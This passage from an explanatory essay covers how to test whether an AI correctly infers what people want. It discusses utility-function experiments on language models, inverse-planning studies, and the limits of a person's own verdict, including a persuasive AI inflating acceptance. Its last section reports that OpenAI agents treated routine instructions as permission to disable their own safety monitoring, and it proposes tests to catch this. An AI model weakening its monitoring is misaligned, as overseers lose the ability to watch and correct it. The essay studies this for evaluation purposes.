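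Zhou and Ackerman next asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won a competition. The model had previously ranked some of these outcomes highly and others low. If the utility functions described goals that the models would work towards, the models should have produced better work when the prize was an outcome they had ranked highly.

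| What changed in the prompt | How often blind judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| A high-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| A plea for effort instead of no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. The others show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges, which were also language models, could tell the difference. The utility functions therefore described how the models answered one kind of question but did not predict how hard they would work. The functions may still describe real but limited preferences, just as a human translator might care which charity receives a donation and translate equally well either way.

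A sign-flipped account would pass any test that only checks predictions, even in unfamiliar surroundings, because it predicts the same behaviour as the correct account. To catch it, a tester could give the inferred reward function to a competent planner in a simulation and look at the result. If the novelist's inferred goal had the wrong sign, the planner would destroy his manuscript. The test still depends on human judgement, because somebody has to recognise this as a bad result.

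### Agreeing with human observers

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested whether the noisy-rationality formula could reproduce people's judgements about others' goals. Participants watched a dot, which they were told was an alien, move through a maze containing places marked A, B and C. When the animation paused, they rated how likely each place was to be the alien's goal. The researchers compared the average ratings with the predictions of several models that used the formula.

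Participants paid attention to what the alien could have done. In some mazes, a gap in a wall offered a short cut to B. If the alien walked round the wall instead and then made a few ambiguous moves, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, since an alien heading for B would have used the gap.

The table shows the correlation between each model's answers and people's, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none. For the last column, participants watched an alien travel to its goal and then predicted its route from a new starting point.

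| What the model assumes about the alien | Goal now | Goal at an earlier moment | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Its goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| It may visit another place on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| It wants whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best model in each column matches people's judgements very closely, which is good evidence that people reason about goals in roughly this way, at least in mazes. But the crude rule in the last row, which ignores everything before the latest move, does almost as well in the first two columns and fails only when the starting point changes. A poor method can therefore correlate highly with human judgement if most of the test cases are easy.

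These figures measure agreement with people, not whether those people were right. They also come from averages over 16 to 23 participants, which hide disagreements between individuals.

Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, extended the approach to people building with blocks. Their model simulates the planning behind a builder's actions, including the builder's body and the physics of the blocks, so it can recognise, for instance, that someone has removed a block to let others fall into place. Its answers were close to people's judgements, and closer than those of OpenAI's GPT-5, a general-purpose language model.

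Experiments of this kind usually tell everyone what the possible goals are. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) points out that this skips a step, since human observers first have to work out which alternatives to consider. It uses a language model to generate them. Skipping the step makes a test much easier, because a wrong list can mislead even a careful reasoner, as it did in the example of the shopper and her peanuts.

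Agreement on a set of test cases also doesn't guarantee agreement elsewhere. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that language models and people decide by different mechanisms even when their choices look alike, so their choices may differ in untested cases. If human observers are wrong, an AI that agrees with them will be wrong too. For example, most people watching the shopper would also have assumed that she had seen both packets.

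### The person's own verdict

The person whose wants the AI is inferring has information that no observer has. She could read the AI's account of her, look at its evidence, think about it for a week and say whether she accepts it. This is the only test here that could detect an unusual want that other people would never guess.

A person's acceptance of the AI's account of what she wants is better evidence that the account is correct if she would be unlikely to accept a false one. Suppose people accept 90% of correct accounts and 80% of accounts that the AI wrote about someone else. If an account has an even chance of being correct before she sees it, her acceptance raises that chance to only 53%. If people accept just 10% of the false accounts, her acceptance raises it to 90%. Testers could measure both rates by mixing in false accounts without telling people which ones are false.

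A persuasive AI could push both rates towards 100%, in which case her acceptance would not be evidence that the inference worked. To check for this, testers could have a second AI argue equally hard for the opposite conclusion. If she accepts whichever account she hears last, they have learned that the AIs are persuasive but little about her.

Her refusal isn't decisive either. Fred would probably deny that he hates Steve, since he invented a better reason for wanting to kill him. The tester in the Chalmers thread was right that his own denial could not settle whether the AI had a bug. A sensible AI would treat such a denial as a reason to leave the matter alone, because wrongly overruling it would do much more harm than waiting.

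### Instructions taken as permission

*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI described agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, which nobody had asked them to do. Testing how well the agents predicted people's choices in everyday work would probably not have exposed the problem, because an instruction usually permits the ordinary steps needed to carry it out.

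A test in new surroundings might have caught it, especially one with a control like Warneken and Tomasello's. Testers could give an agent the same instruction twice, once where the easiest way to follow it is harmless and once where the easiest way would switch off a safeguard. An agent that understood what the instruction was for would go ahead in the first case and stop or ask in the second.

OpenAI said it was developing evaluations of whether models tend to evade monitoring, but that it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation" for what the agents did. The agents may have misjudged what people wanted, or judged it correctly and given it too little weight. Better inference would help only in the first case.
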